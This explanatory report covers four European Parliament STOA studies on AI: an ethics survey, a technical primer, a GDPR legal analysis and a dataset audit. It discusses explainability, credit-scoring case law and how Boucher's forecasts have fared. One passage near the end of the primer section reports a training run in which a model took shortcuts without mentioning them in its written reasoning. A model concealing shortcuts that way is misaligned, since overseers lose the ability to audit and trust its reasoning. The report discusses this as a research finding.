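# The European Parliament's STOA studies on AI ethics, explainability, data protection and dataset auditing

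## What STOA is and how its AI studies are made

The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) is a body of Members of the European Parliament that commissions studies on science and technology for the Parliament's own use. This report describes four of the studies on artificial intelligence (AI) that STOA published between March 2020 and July 2022: a survey of AI ethics, a primer on how the technology works, a legal analysis of AI under the EU's data protection law, and an examination of bias in the datasets behind automated decisions. The first three came out before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and the fourth came out while that law was still a draft. For some years STOA presented its AI work under the label "Centre for Artificial Intelligence" (C4AI).

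### The Panel and its staff

STOA's initials come from an older name, "Scientific and Technological Option Assessment". In October 1985 the Parliament adopted a report by Rolf Linkohr, then a Member, on setting up the office. According to STOA's *History and mission*, it opened as a pilot project in March 1987 and became permanent in September 1988. The Panel that now runs it has 27 seats. Eleven standing committees fill 26 of them, and the Parliament's Vice-President responsible for STOA holds the other. Members serve renewable terms of two and a half years. They elect a chair and two vice-chairs, who form the Panel's Bureau with the Vice-President. Eva Kaili, a Greek Social Democrat, was chair from 2017 to 2021, when most of the work on the four studies took place. *Linking tech, science & policy* (Filote and Furman, 2024) reported that the Panel re-elected Christian Ehler, a German Christian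 Democrat, as chair in October 2024.

These are politicians, and they do not do the research. Their staff work in the Scientific Foresight Unit, part of the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department. The unit is small. STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) lists nine people who worked under its head during the year, several for only a few months, as well as assistants, trainees and the staff of a science-communication office. The unit's staff specialise in technology assessment, the study of how new technologies affect society. Parliaments use it to prepare for decisions on subjects in which few members are experts.

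STOA's budgets are also small. For 2021 the Parliament set aside up to €650,000 for STOA's outside expertise, and STOA committed €428,120 of it. About 41% went to two studies under a standing contract with a pool of pre-selected contractors, and about 40% to fifteen studies for which STOA negotiated directly with a single candidate. If those shares cover only the studies, the first kind cost roughly €88,000 each on average and the second under €12,000. STOA spent 0.3%, or about €1,300, on peer review. Readers should not assume that a STOA study has gone through anything like a scientific journal's refereeing, although reviewers may work unpaid and officials read drafts as part of their jobs.

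### From a proposal to a published study

Any Member or body of the Parliament may propose a project. The Panel decides on the proposal, on its Bureau's recommendation, and one or more Panel members then oversee the work. The Panel's control can be light in practice. Three Panel members attended its meeting of 15 November 2018, according to the minutes (STOA, 2018). The chair told them that all projects were on schedule and, hearing no objection, announced that work would proceed. One set of minutes is little evidence of the usual turnout, but approving work in the absence of objections leaves the substance of a study to its authors and the official in charge.

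*The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (Sartor, 2020) illustrates the whole process, from proposal to publication. Kaili proposed the study and the Panel requested it. Giovanni Sartor led the research at the European University Institute in Florence and wrote the text with Francesca Lagioia. Mihalis Kritikos of the Scientific Foresight Unit was the "administrator responsible", the official who manages the contract and the contact with the authors. The project ran from December 2018 to June 2020, according to the project database of EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices. The Panel heard interim findings during the project, and the European Parliament (2020) published the finished study on 25 June.

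Kritikos (2020) then introduced the study to the public in *GDPR and AI*, calling its legal analysis "meticulous" and its policy options "realistic". He managed the project, so his praise doesn't count as an independent assessment. García Higuera (2022), in *STOA study on auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making*, also announced a study he had supervised. STOA's blog is a good guide to what a study covers, but readers need other sources to judge its quality.

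The study came with an options brief, a short paper that sets out policy options for Members who will not read the full text. The four-page brief that STOA (2020) issued under the GDPR study's title has twelve headed entries on points of law that need clarifying and four on procedure, such as public debate and guidance for organisations that process data.

Not all studies are contracted out. Philip Boucher, who worked in the Scientific Foresight Unit, wrote the primer *Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020) to give Members accessible information on AI techniques, their effects and the possible responses. It took about four months (March to June 2020), according to the EPTA entry for STOA's *Artificial intelligence*, compared with about eighteen for the GDPR study.

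### Whose opinion a study is

Every one of these publications carries the same disclaimer: it is background material for Members and staff, its authors alone are responsible for the content, and any opinions in it "should not be taken to represent an official position of the Parliament". The wording is the same even when the author works for the Parliament, as Boucher did. Phrases such as "the European Parliament found" or "the Parliament recommends" are therefore wrong when applied to a STOA study. The Parliament takes positions by voting on resolutions and legislation, and Members do not vote on whether a study's findings are correct.

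The "options" in STOA's studies are possible measures that Members are free to take up, and nobody is required to respond to them. Under STOA's rules, studies should identify "the options for the best courses of action to take", and Ewa Kopacz, the Vice-President responsible for STOA until 2021, described them in the annual report as options "that may be adopted". A formal recommendation would have the backing of the body that issued it.

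The studies differ a good deal in their language, though. Boucher laid out more than 100 measures as options, including competing answers to the same question, such as writing special rules for AI or updating the general ones. The GDPR brief mostly lists what "should" be clarified, specified or facilitated, and it reads as firm advice from two lawyers, but the firmer wording doesn't give it higher standing in the Parliament.

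### The Centre for Artificial Intelligence

The Panel set up C4AI by a decision of 19 December 2019. Kaili announced it on 29 January 2020, at the end of a Brussels workshop whose main speaker was Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for digital policy. According to *Artificial intelligence made in Europe* (Kritikos, 2020), the Centre was meant to coordinate work on AI, set global standards, offer a public space for debate and supply expertise on what AI can and cannot do. *STOA and the OECD Global Parliamentary Network join forces* (García Higuera, 2020) records that Kaili also wanted it to promote "public trust, transparency and reflection" and to help legislators.

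The Centre that followed was more modest. By January 2021, the aim had changed from setting global standards to helping the EU influence them. The Centre worked within the STOA Panel and on the Panel's decisions, not as a separate body. It had a web page with a glossary, an overview of legislation and a list of publications, but the annual report for 2021 also counts STOA's ordinary AI studies and workshops as the Centre's output. Through a partnership with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), announced in December 2020, STOA also ran a joint event for parliamentarians and produced three podcasts.

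Much of the work published under the Centre's label predates the Centre. STOA's *AI Repository* (2021), the Centre's catalogue, lists 39 publications, of which 22 date from before the Panel's decision, the earliest from June 2016. Twelve of those 22 are STOA's own, and the rest come from other parts of the research service. Among the four studies here, the GDPR study had been running for a year when the Centre was created. A study on automation and the future of work, which STOA published in January 2021, had begun in September 2019. Boucher started his primer after the Centre's launch, but it returns to the questions of two briefings from March 2019. One covers how AI works, and the other is STOA's *Why artificial intelligence matters*, begun in October 2018.

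The EPTA entry for STOA's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* lists the project as running only from January to March 2020. The work may well have begun earlier, since three months is very little time for six authors to survey the world's ethics initiatives and finish the text.

As of April 2026, the text of the Parliament's page on STOA's *AI-related activities* no longer mentioned the Centre and did not explain the change. It still carried the Centre's statement of purpose, about "the quality and coherence of discussion and policy-making", almost word for word, but with STOA in place of the Centre. STOA's work on AI evidently continues, and C4AI is best understood as a name that the Panel gave to part of that work from the end of 2019.

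### The four studies

Outside teams wrote the remaining two studies. According to Kritikos's *Mapping the AI ethics initiatives terrain* (2020), Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues at the University of the West of England wrote *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, again on a proposal from Kaili. Iñigo de Miguel Beriain and six co-authors from three Spanish institutions wrote STOA's *Auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making systems* (2022). Lawyers and philosophers at the University of the Basque Country and the biomedical research network CIBERER covered the law, and specialists at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center covered the technology.

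| Date | Authors | Question | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Bird and colleagues | Which ethical problems does AI raise, and what do existing guidelines and strategies do about them? | Survey of literature and guidelines, with three case studies |
| June 2020 | Boucher | How does AI work, why does it matter, and what can policymakers do? | Survey of techniques, effects and possible measures |
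| June 2020 | Sartor and Lagioia | Can AI that uses personal data comply with the GDPR? | Legal interpretation |
| July 2022 | De Miguel Beriain and six co-authors, for STOA | How does bias enter AI systems through datasets, and which rules could reduce it? | Technical literature review and legal analysis, with expert seminars |

The four studies draw on other people's research, published guidelines, legal texts and conversations with experts, so their evidence becomes outdated as those sources do. None of the four teams built or tested an AI system for its study.

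### Machine learning and the two laws

In older AI, human experts wrote the rules and the computer followed them step by step. In machine learning, the computer works out its own rules by searching training data, a large set of examples, for correlations. The result is a model, which links inputs to the answers that are probably right. A bank might train a model on thousands of past loans, each marked as repaid or not, and then use it to predict whether a new applicant will repay.

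Such a system uses personal data in two ways. Past borrowers' records help to build the model, and the applicant's details go into it to produce a judgement about that person. Sartor and Lagioia treat these as different uses with different risks, and much of their legal argument depends on this distinction. The model may also be so complex that nobody can readily say why it turned an applicant down. Boucher's glossary defines explainability as how easily humans can understand and explain the inner workings of an algorithm, either for one decision or for its overall logic.

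The GDPR governs the processing of personal data. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The GDPR does not mention AI, but many of its provisions are relevant to it. Sartor and Lagioia began work about seven months after the regulation began to apply, when courts had had little time to interpret it.

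The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with AI systems and models whether or not they use personal data. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024. As adopted, it applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices apply from February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and most of the rest from August 2026, with a further year for AI in certain regulated products. When De Miguel Beriain and colleagues commented on the Act in 2022, it was still a draft, and they warned that its wording would probably change.

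STOA takes some credit for the AI Act. *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament's legislative term*, published by its communications arm, the European Science-Media Hub, describes the Panel's work as "feeding the discussions" in the Parliament that led to the Act. Filote and Furman, writing on STOA's blog, went further and gave the Panel a "crucial role" in shaping EU regulation of AI. Both statements come from an interested party, and neither links a study to an amendment or article of the Act. The annual report lists the AI Act among the files relevant to several projects, which shows where STOA hoped the studies would be useful but doesn't show whether anyone used them.

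The studies may have influenced the AI Act, since Panel members also sat on the committees that handled it. But similarities between the studies and the Act are weak evidence of this. At the January 2020 workshop, before any of the four studies had appeared, Vestager was already arguing for caution over high-risk uses of AI, and the panellists agreed that regulation should start from an assessment of risk.

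## Surveys of AI ethics and of how AI works

Two of the 2020 studies are surveys: Bird and colleagues' review of AI ethics and Boucher's primer on the technology.

### Twenty-two ethics initiatives

Bird and colleagues counted at least 22 sets of ethical principles for AI that had appeared since January 2017. Their table of initiatives also has 22 rows, but it lists organisations and projects, and it names a publication for fewer than half of them. They introduce the table without explaining how they chose the initiatives. It includes the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body; the UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions; a Finnish company that offers software for checking AI systems; and a German institute that started with $7.5 million from Facebook. Eleven of the initiatives are European, nine are American, one is Canadian and one is Japanese.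 None comes from China, India, Africa or Latin America, so any agreement among the 22 is only among initiatives from rich countries.

The team compared the initiatives by reading them and grouping their concerns under twelve kinds of harm, including human rights, emotional harm, accountability, environmental damage and existential risk. They did not score the initiatives or count how many raised each concern, and they described agreement with words such as "all" and "several".

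According to the study, all the initiatives hold that AI must not infringe basic human rights and treat transparency and accountability as important. The vast majority also call for AI systems to be open to audit, so that someone is held accountable for any harm. The claim about all the initiatives is probably too strong, because the table's entries for two European robotics networks, euRobotics and EUROP, mention talent, competitiveness and economic impact but not transparency.

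Besides the general agreement, there are some specific proposals. The IEEE wanted different kinds of transparency for different people. A robot's user might need a button to ask why it did something, while an accident investigator would need a recorder like an aircraft's black box. The UNI Global Union also asked for such a recorder. But much of this detail comes from one IEEE document, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), and one of the team's two interviewees came from the initiative behind it. Several of the twelve headings include little from anyone else.

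### Gaps in the official frameworks

Bird and colleagues looked for gaps in two official frameworks by checking them against the ethical issues from their literature review. The EU framework consisted of a 2018 Commission policy paper and the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the Commission's High-Level Expert Group wrote in 2019. The other framework was the OECD's principles, which 42 countries adopted in May 2019. At least one of the frameworks dealt in some form with the vast majority of the issues. Bird and colleagues highlighted five gaps: fair sharing of AI's benefits, responsibility for what AI does, exploitation of workers, energy use, and effects on human relationships.

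AI systems depend on people who tag images, answer queries that a chatbot cannot understand, and watch violent or abusive material so that platforms can delete it. Many work outside the protection of labour law, and some who vet such material report panic attacks and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress. Under the EU guidelines, developers should trace their data and methods, but Bird and colleagues point out in their options brief that this does not extend to the human work. The checklist in the guidelines also omits the question of who benefits from a system, whether in profits, data or solutions.

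The brief cites an estimate by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) that developing one language-processing model, including all the tuning and experiments, can emit over seven times as much carbon as an average person does in a year. The EU guidelines mention energy use in data centres but leave unclear whether their principle of preventing harm covers using up resources or running on polluting power. They also require an AI system to make clear that its sociability is simulated, but contain little about what happens when people grow attached to machines anyway.

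Responsibility is the weakest of the five. Bird and colleagues describe a real difficulty: a system that keeps learning may drift so far from its original program that it is hard to blame the programmer. Yet in their detailed comparison they judge that both frameworks deal adequately with accountability, and they find more than ten conditions for it in the EU guidelines. The gap they identify is narrower, in that the OECD principles do not address liability for crimes that people commit with AI. The options brief leaves responsibility and relationships out of its list of main gaps and adds financial crime.

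Several of the brief's options involve disclosure. Developers would monitor their energy use and publish their carbon footprints, large companies would report how they share the benefits of AI, and products would show how much human work went into them. Other options go further, with taxes on AI, retraining and support for people who lose their jobs, and laws that steer innovation towards urgent environmental problems. The most ambitious option is to declare that AI is not a private good and should be available for the benefit of all, but the brief does not explain how this declaration would change the law.

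In the brief, Bird and colleagues raise two ideas for enforcement that are in tension, and they do not choose between them. Developers could bear the burden of proving that a system is safe but be free to choose how, or a single regulator could issue "prescriptive guidance" to national authorities.

### A citation in a parliamentary report

In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), completed in October of that year, the Legal Affairs Committee asked the Commission to propose a law on AI ethics. The report opens with 26 entries listing treaties, laws and documents that the committee took into account. One entry names five STOA publications, including the March study.

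The study's inclusion in the list proves that whoever drafted the list knew of it and thought it relevant, but not that the committee's members read it or that any clause came from it. The draft resolution shares some of the study's themes, such as letting citizens share in the benefits of AI, but the committee could have taken much the same ideas from the EU ethics guidelines and the OECD principles, which are on the same list. The committee preferred a supervisory authority in each member state, with coordination at EU level, to one regulator that instructs the rest. Showing influence would take more specific evidence, such as an amendment whose author credits the study.

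### From principles to a written record

A list of principles doesn't specify who must do what before a system goes into use. Aimee van Wynsberghe of Delft University of Technology addressed this problem for STOA in *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy* (June 2020). She was co-director of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, one of the 22 initiatives in the March study. According to Kritikos, she regards AI in society as an ongoing experiment that needs ethical limits in advance and constant monitoring afterwards.

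Her proposals are aimed at public bodies that want to use AI and at companies that build it for them. Each organisation would carry out an "ethical technology assessment" to find problems at the outset, then write an "Accountability Report" in response. The report would record which ethical problems the organisation had seen and what it had decided, so that others could later check whether it had done what it said. She also proposed a certificate for "data hygiene" and a duty to show what the system is for. Kritikos mentions some of the difficulties she saw: who should complete the assessment, what part ethicists should play, and whether small firms could afford it.

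### Boucher's three waves

Boucher divides AI into three waves. The first, symbolic AI, dominated from the 1950s to the 1990s. It follows rules written by experts and suits tasks such as calculating income tax, where the rules are strict and the facts are numbers. Symbolic systems can also handle borderline cases through "fuzzy logic", in which a statement such as "this patient has a fever" can have any truth value between 0 and 1. They do badly where the rules keep changing or have too many exceptions. Boucher writes that millions of if-then rules could not capture all that a doctor knows.

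The second wave is machine learning, chiefly neural networks. A network takes in data, such as the pixels of a photograph, and passes signals through layers of simple units, each of which combines the signals it receives and sends one on. An untrained network gives useless answers. Training measures how far each answer is from the correct one and adjusts the units a little to reduce the error, starting with the last layer and working backwards. Boucher compares this to a hiker coming down a mountain in fog, who sees only a metre ahead and always takes the steepest way down. The hiker may end up in a ditch halfway down, and training can likewise stop at a poor solution, so engineers repeat it from different starting points.

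The study's third wave consists of AI that did not exist at the time of writing, ranging from machines with human-level general intelligence to more modest systems that could explain themselves.

This account makes it fairly clear why learned systems are harder to explain than symbolic ones. In a symbolic system, an expert wrote each rule, and somebody can find it and give the reason for it. Nobody chose the settings of a trained network. An engineer can trace, step by step, how they led to a particular answer, but the arithmetic doesn't explain why those settings produce good answers.

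A neural network can give correct answers for a bad reason. Boucher describes one that learned to distinguish wolves from dogs and did well on its data, but it was checking the pictures for snow, which could not be detected from its score. In another case, engineers had a network generate pictures of what it had learned to recognise as a dumbbell, and each dumbbell had a human arm attached. The training pictures had apparently included too few dumbbells on their own.

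### Four transparency challenges

Opaque models are only one of four transparency challenges that Boucher describes, and better science would solve only that one.

Commercial secrecy is deliberate. A shop can use machine learning to estimate the most each customer would pay, set a high shelf price, and send individual discounts that lower the price to that estimate. Only the shop sees every customer's price. Political campaigns can tailor messages to individual voters in the same way, and intellectual property rules can prevent investigators from examining the algorithm.

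People may also not know that they are dealing with a machine when they talk to a chatbot or when software sorts their loan or job applications. Conversely, some firms advertise AI but quietly hire people to do the work.

The last challenge concerns the aims of AI development as a whole. He writes that promoters talk about health care but avoid mentioning the military and surveillance uses they fully expect.

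| Challenge | Measures that would help | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Tools that show which inputs mattered, or what change would have altered the result; human review of decisions | The tools suit developers and expert auditors better than the people affected |
| Commercial secrecy | Mandatory audits; public records of prices, adverts and campaign messages, and of how the sender chose the recipients; protection for whistleblowers | Authorities need technical skill and money to carry out audits |
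| Not knowing whether one is dealing with a machine | A right to know how far humans or AI produce and deliver a service | Knowing that a machine decided doesn't tell anyone why |
| Undisclosed aims | Public dialogue that covers all the expected uses | Dialogue that changes nothing can damage trust |

Boucher presents the measures in the upper three rows as a group, and the table's pairings are based on what each measure would do. He does not connect these measures with undisclosed aims, and the closest his study comes to addressing such aims is a set of options on public debate. This is a weakness in the scheme, because an audit can reveal what a system does but not what its owner plans to build next.

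He bases his case for audits on the car emissions scandal, from which regulators learned that inspectors sometimes need to look inside a product as well as test the finished version. Authorities could require audits of firms under suspicion or of every high-risk system, or make an audit a condition of access to public data.

Human review is less reliable than it sounds. In the same study, Boucher reports experiments in which people reversed their own correct decisions to agree with a computer's wrong advice. A reviewer who cannot see why the system reached its result is poorly placed to resist it, so review works best together with an explanation. Whether the GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation is a question for the legal analysis.

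### A menu without a ranking

These measures are a small part of Boucher's list, which has three groups (regulation and the economy, technology, and society) with seven themes in each. He presents the measures as options and does not rank them or estimate their cost. He often notes a drawback, for instance that a kill switch may come too late or that a ban may drive research underground.

A survey of this kind is useful to a Member of the Parliament who is new to the subject because it shows how wide the choice is and which problems the official texts have passed over, such as hidden labour and energy. It can't show which option works. For example, finding out whether public records of political adverts change how campaigns behave would require comparing campaigns with and without them, and neither study does this. The number of initiatives behind a proposal isn't evidence for it either,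 since bodies that read and copy one another tend to agree.

Boucher's remark on mass screening better shows how to judge a particular use. He writes that a tool for spotting suspects in busy public places would produce dozens of false alarms a day even if it were 99.99% accurate. He gives no crowd size, but if 300,000 people passed by each day and the tool wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would produce 30 false alarms a day, or nearly 11,000 a year.

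Suppose also that three wanted people walk past each day and the tool catches all of them. The police then receive 33 alarms, of which three, or about 9%, are correct. The share is this low because wanted people are so rare in a crowd that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces more false alarms than correct ones. The same error rate would hardly matter in a phone that checks its owner's face, a use that Boucher mentions as generally acceptable. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a legislator who doesn't also know how many people the system will check and what share of them it is meant to find.

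### How the forecasts have fared

Boucher was cautious about prediction and noted a case in which progress had outpaced a forecast. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a computer might beat the world champion at Go within a decade, and it took three years. Some of Boucher's own judgements about the limits of AI have held up better than others. He wrote that the AI of 2020 lacked the creativity and imagination that are routine for humans, and that its abilities did not carry over well from one task to another. He predicted that overcoming such limits would take at least one "paradigm shift".

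The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence that AI can create. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A computer can check the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), which work on proof-checking software, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, so the two share the credit.

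Khanna, Putterman and Song published a new algorithm that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. It runs in time proportional to the network's size and doesn't rely on chance. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

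Boucher had argued that the impression of creativity fades once one sees that the machine only follows procedures. Machines still only follow procedures, but they now produce ideas that specialists had failed to find for decades. One can still hold that a machine has no inner experience of imagining anything, but that is a different claim that a proof cannot settle.

His view that AI generalises poorly has also become less convincing. He had in mind AI that played chess or recognised cats, whereas Claude is a general-purpose assistant that contributed to a major proof in number theory. Mathematics is a favourable test, though, because a computer can check every step of a proof, and these results do not address his further point that machines need far more information than people do to learn. Today's models are still neural networks that learn by reducing error and by trial and error, both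 of which he placed in the second wave. Whether the improvements since 2020 amount to a paradigm shift depends on how strictly one defines the term.

His prediction about explanation has held up much better. He wrote that a dependable self-explaining AI might remain elusive in the medium to long term. Many models now write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer, but this reasoning is not always a dependable explanation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

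This was one training run, and an accident, so the figures are weak evidence of how often other models leave things out. But they show that a model's written reasoning can look cleaner while becoming less complete. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning alone would have seen fewer shortcuts and concluded that the model had improved.

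## Legal analysis of AI under the GDPR

In 2020 Sartor and Lagioia concluded that organisations can use AI on personal data without breaking the GDPR, but that the regulation is too vague to show them how. They interpreted the GDPR's articles using its recitals (explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and are not binding on their own), earlier court rulings and the opinions of data protection authorities. This kind of legal interpretation can show that a court could adopt a reading, but not that it will. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on several points that they had to leave undecided.

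### Training a model and applying it

The loan example shows why the study separates training a model from applying it to a person. The bank records each past borrower's name, age, economic condition, education and job, and whether the borrower defaulted, all of which is personal data. The finished model links combinations of features to a likelihood of default. According to the study, the model contains no personal data, and at most data about groups, because its correlations apply to everyone who fits a description, such as people on low incomes in poor neighbourhoods.

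When a new applicant asks for a loan, the details on her form are collected data. The default risk score that the model returns is inferred data, which she never gave the bank. It is also personal data, at least when the bank may act on it. The applicant therefore has a right to see the score, and the bank needs a legal basis for producing it.

Correcting the score is harder. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) the Court held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, but that the candidate cannot use data protection law to have them changed. However, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, took the view that people subject to automated profiling may correct even a probabilistic inference by supplying more specific facts. Sartor and Lagioia give the example of two universities. Students from A may have lower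 skills on average than students from B, but a top student from A should be able to contest a prediction that ranks her below an average student from B.

### Reusing data and limiting its amount

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a controller collects data for specified purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Machine learning strains this rule because the bank collected its repayment records to manage loans, not to train a model. Under the Working Party's test, compatibility depends on how far the new purpose is from the old one, what people would expect, how the reuse affects them, and what safeguards are in place.

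Sartor and Lagioia apply the test leniently to training and strictly to individual predictions. Training a model on thousands of borrowers' records has little effect on any one borrower, whose record hardly changes the model. The main danger is misuse of the stored records, which good security can reduce. A prediction about a named person, however, affects that person directly. For example, feeding medical records into a model that sets the patient's insurance price would fail the test.

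The study also separates training from prediction when it considers the legal basis for processing. Article 6 allows processing for a controller's legitimate interests unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh them. Training can meet this standard if the bank pseudonymises the records, replacing names with codes that can be reversed only with separately held information, and anonymises them once the model is complete. For predictions about individuals, the study recommends that the bank ask for consent and offer an opt-out.

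Data minimisation, which limits personal data to what a purpose requires, looks like a worse fit for a technique that searches large datasets for unexpected patterns. *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* interprets it as a rule of proportionality, under which a controller may add data if the benefit outweighs the extra risk, and may make the data harder to connect to people instead of holding less. This is the weaker part of the study's case. The study acknowledges that pseudonymisation leaves the amount of data unchanged and that Article 25 casts doubt on keeping data for purposes not yet defined.

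They also rely on the GDPR's presumption that reusing data for statistics is compatible with the original purpose. Recital 162 limits this to cases where neither the data nor the results support decisions about a particular person. The presumption therefore suits market research, but a bank that trains a model to make such decisions has to go through the ordinary compatibility test.

### Whether a trained model holds personal data

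The study's claim that a finished model contains no personal data has held up the worst of its main points. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request, the European Data Protection Board declined to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the personal data used to train it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, even by accident, are both insignificant, taking into account all the means someone could reasonably be expected to use. Authorities have to judge this case by case.

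The loan example shows why a general rule would be wrong. A simple model with a dozen numerical weights reveals practically nothing about any borrower. But a model could have so many branches that one of them fits a single past customer, such as the only vet in a small village. Anyone who queried the model with that occupation and village would learn whether the vet defaulted. Large language models are even further from the simple case, since some can reproduce passages of their training text.

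Sartor and Lagioia inferred that a controller who must erase someone's data may keep the model trained on that data. This no longer holds in general, because the Board's opinion allows national authorities to order the erasure of a model that a developer trained unlawfully. The Board did accept, as the study had argued, that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training. The opinion guides national authorities but does not bind the courts.

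The law on pseudonymised data has moved in the opposite direction. The study repeats Recital 26's statement that such data remain personal, but also argues that whether data are personal depends on what other information is available. The Court took up this second idea in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte, labelled with codes that Deloitte could not link to individuals. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not personal for everyone in all circumstances. However, the agency's duty to inform people about recipients of their data depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments, which it could.

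A bank that sends pseudonymised loan records to an outside developer would still have to tell its borrowers about the transfer, even if the developer could not realistically identify them. The ruling makes pseudonymisation more useful to developers than the study could safely assume.

### Reasonable inferences

Even a lawful model can produce a bad judgement about someone. Sartor and Lagioia adopt three tests from the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt:

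- **Acceptability:** the input data must be a proper basis for judging people, which excludes features such as sexual orientation.
- **Relevance:** the inferred information must matter to the decision and be proper to use for it. A bank should not infer ethnicity in order to grant a loan.
- **Reliability:** the data, including the training data, and the methods must be accurate and statistically sound.

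The controller would have to show that an inference meets criteria such as reliability and acceptability, and a person could challenge a credit score as well as a loan refusal based on it. Research that leads to no decision about anyone would be exempt. In the study, a toy model trained on a handful of loan applications learns to reject every young applicant and accept every middle-aged one. This rule is unreliable because it rests on too few cases, and many people would also consider it unacceptable.

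The study recommends making these tests a duty but does not claim that the GDPR already imposes one. Recital 71 calls for appropriate statistical procedures and for measures against errors and discrimination, but no article expressly grants a right to a reasonable inference.

### Automated decisions under Article 22

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Sartor and Lagioia read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, provided four conditions are met. There must be a decision, meaning a stance towards a person that someone is likely to act on. It must be based solely on automated processing. That processing must include profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about an individual. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, as when a website automatically refuses credit.

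The profiling condition is the most doubtful, because Article 22 refers to "automated processing, including profiling", which could make profiling optional. The study follows the wording of Recital 71 instead and treats profiling as required. It interprets "solely" according to what people do in practice. A decision falls outside Article 22 if a loan officer considers each case and is free to reject the system's suggestion, but not if the officer merely signs it. The study predicts that reviewers will often merely sign, since checking an opaque system may take more effort than the case seems to be worth.

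The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their own view and contest the outcome. The study interprets "necessary" broadly. Automation might qualify because there are too many job applications for people to review, or because an automated system makes better decisions than people. On that reading, the contract exception covers much of lending and recruitment, and the safeguards matter more than the prohibition.

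*SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023) tested this analysis. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 because it granted no loans, and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

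The study had already given the assignment of a credit score as an example of a decision, and the Court also agreed with it that Article 22 is a prohibition. The Court listed three conditions where the study had four, because it included profiling in the condition on automated processing. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so the case did not settle whether Article 22 covers automated decisions made without profiling. The Court also drew on Recital 71 to describe the necessary safeguards, including sound statistical procedures, which brings the reliability test closer to binding law.

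### The right to an explanation

Recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards for automated decisions, but Article 22 leaves it out. Legislators may have omitted it on purpose, so that explaining individual decisions is only good practice. Alternatively, the words "at least" before the Article's list of safeguards may make the list a minimum, so that a controller may also owe an explanation where practicable. Sartor and Lagioia thought both readings were possible and suspected that the legislators themselves had been unsure.

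In the options brief, Sartor recommended a "best-effort" duty to identify the factors behind an unfavourable decision, balanced against the need to use the most effective technology. The explanation could be general as long as it allowed the person to contest the result. In one example, an applicant with an average income and an existing mortgage is refused another mortgage. She would have been accepted if she had a much higher income or no existing mortgage. The reason given would be the existing mortgage, because it sets her apart from the ordinary applicant with an average income.

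The Court went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court found a right to an explanation in Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The controller must describe, in intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not.

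That is close to the mortgage example, and it works even for opaque models, because a controller can vary the inputs and see how the output changes. Unlike the brief, the Court did not reduce the duty to best efforts. A controller that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

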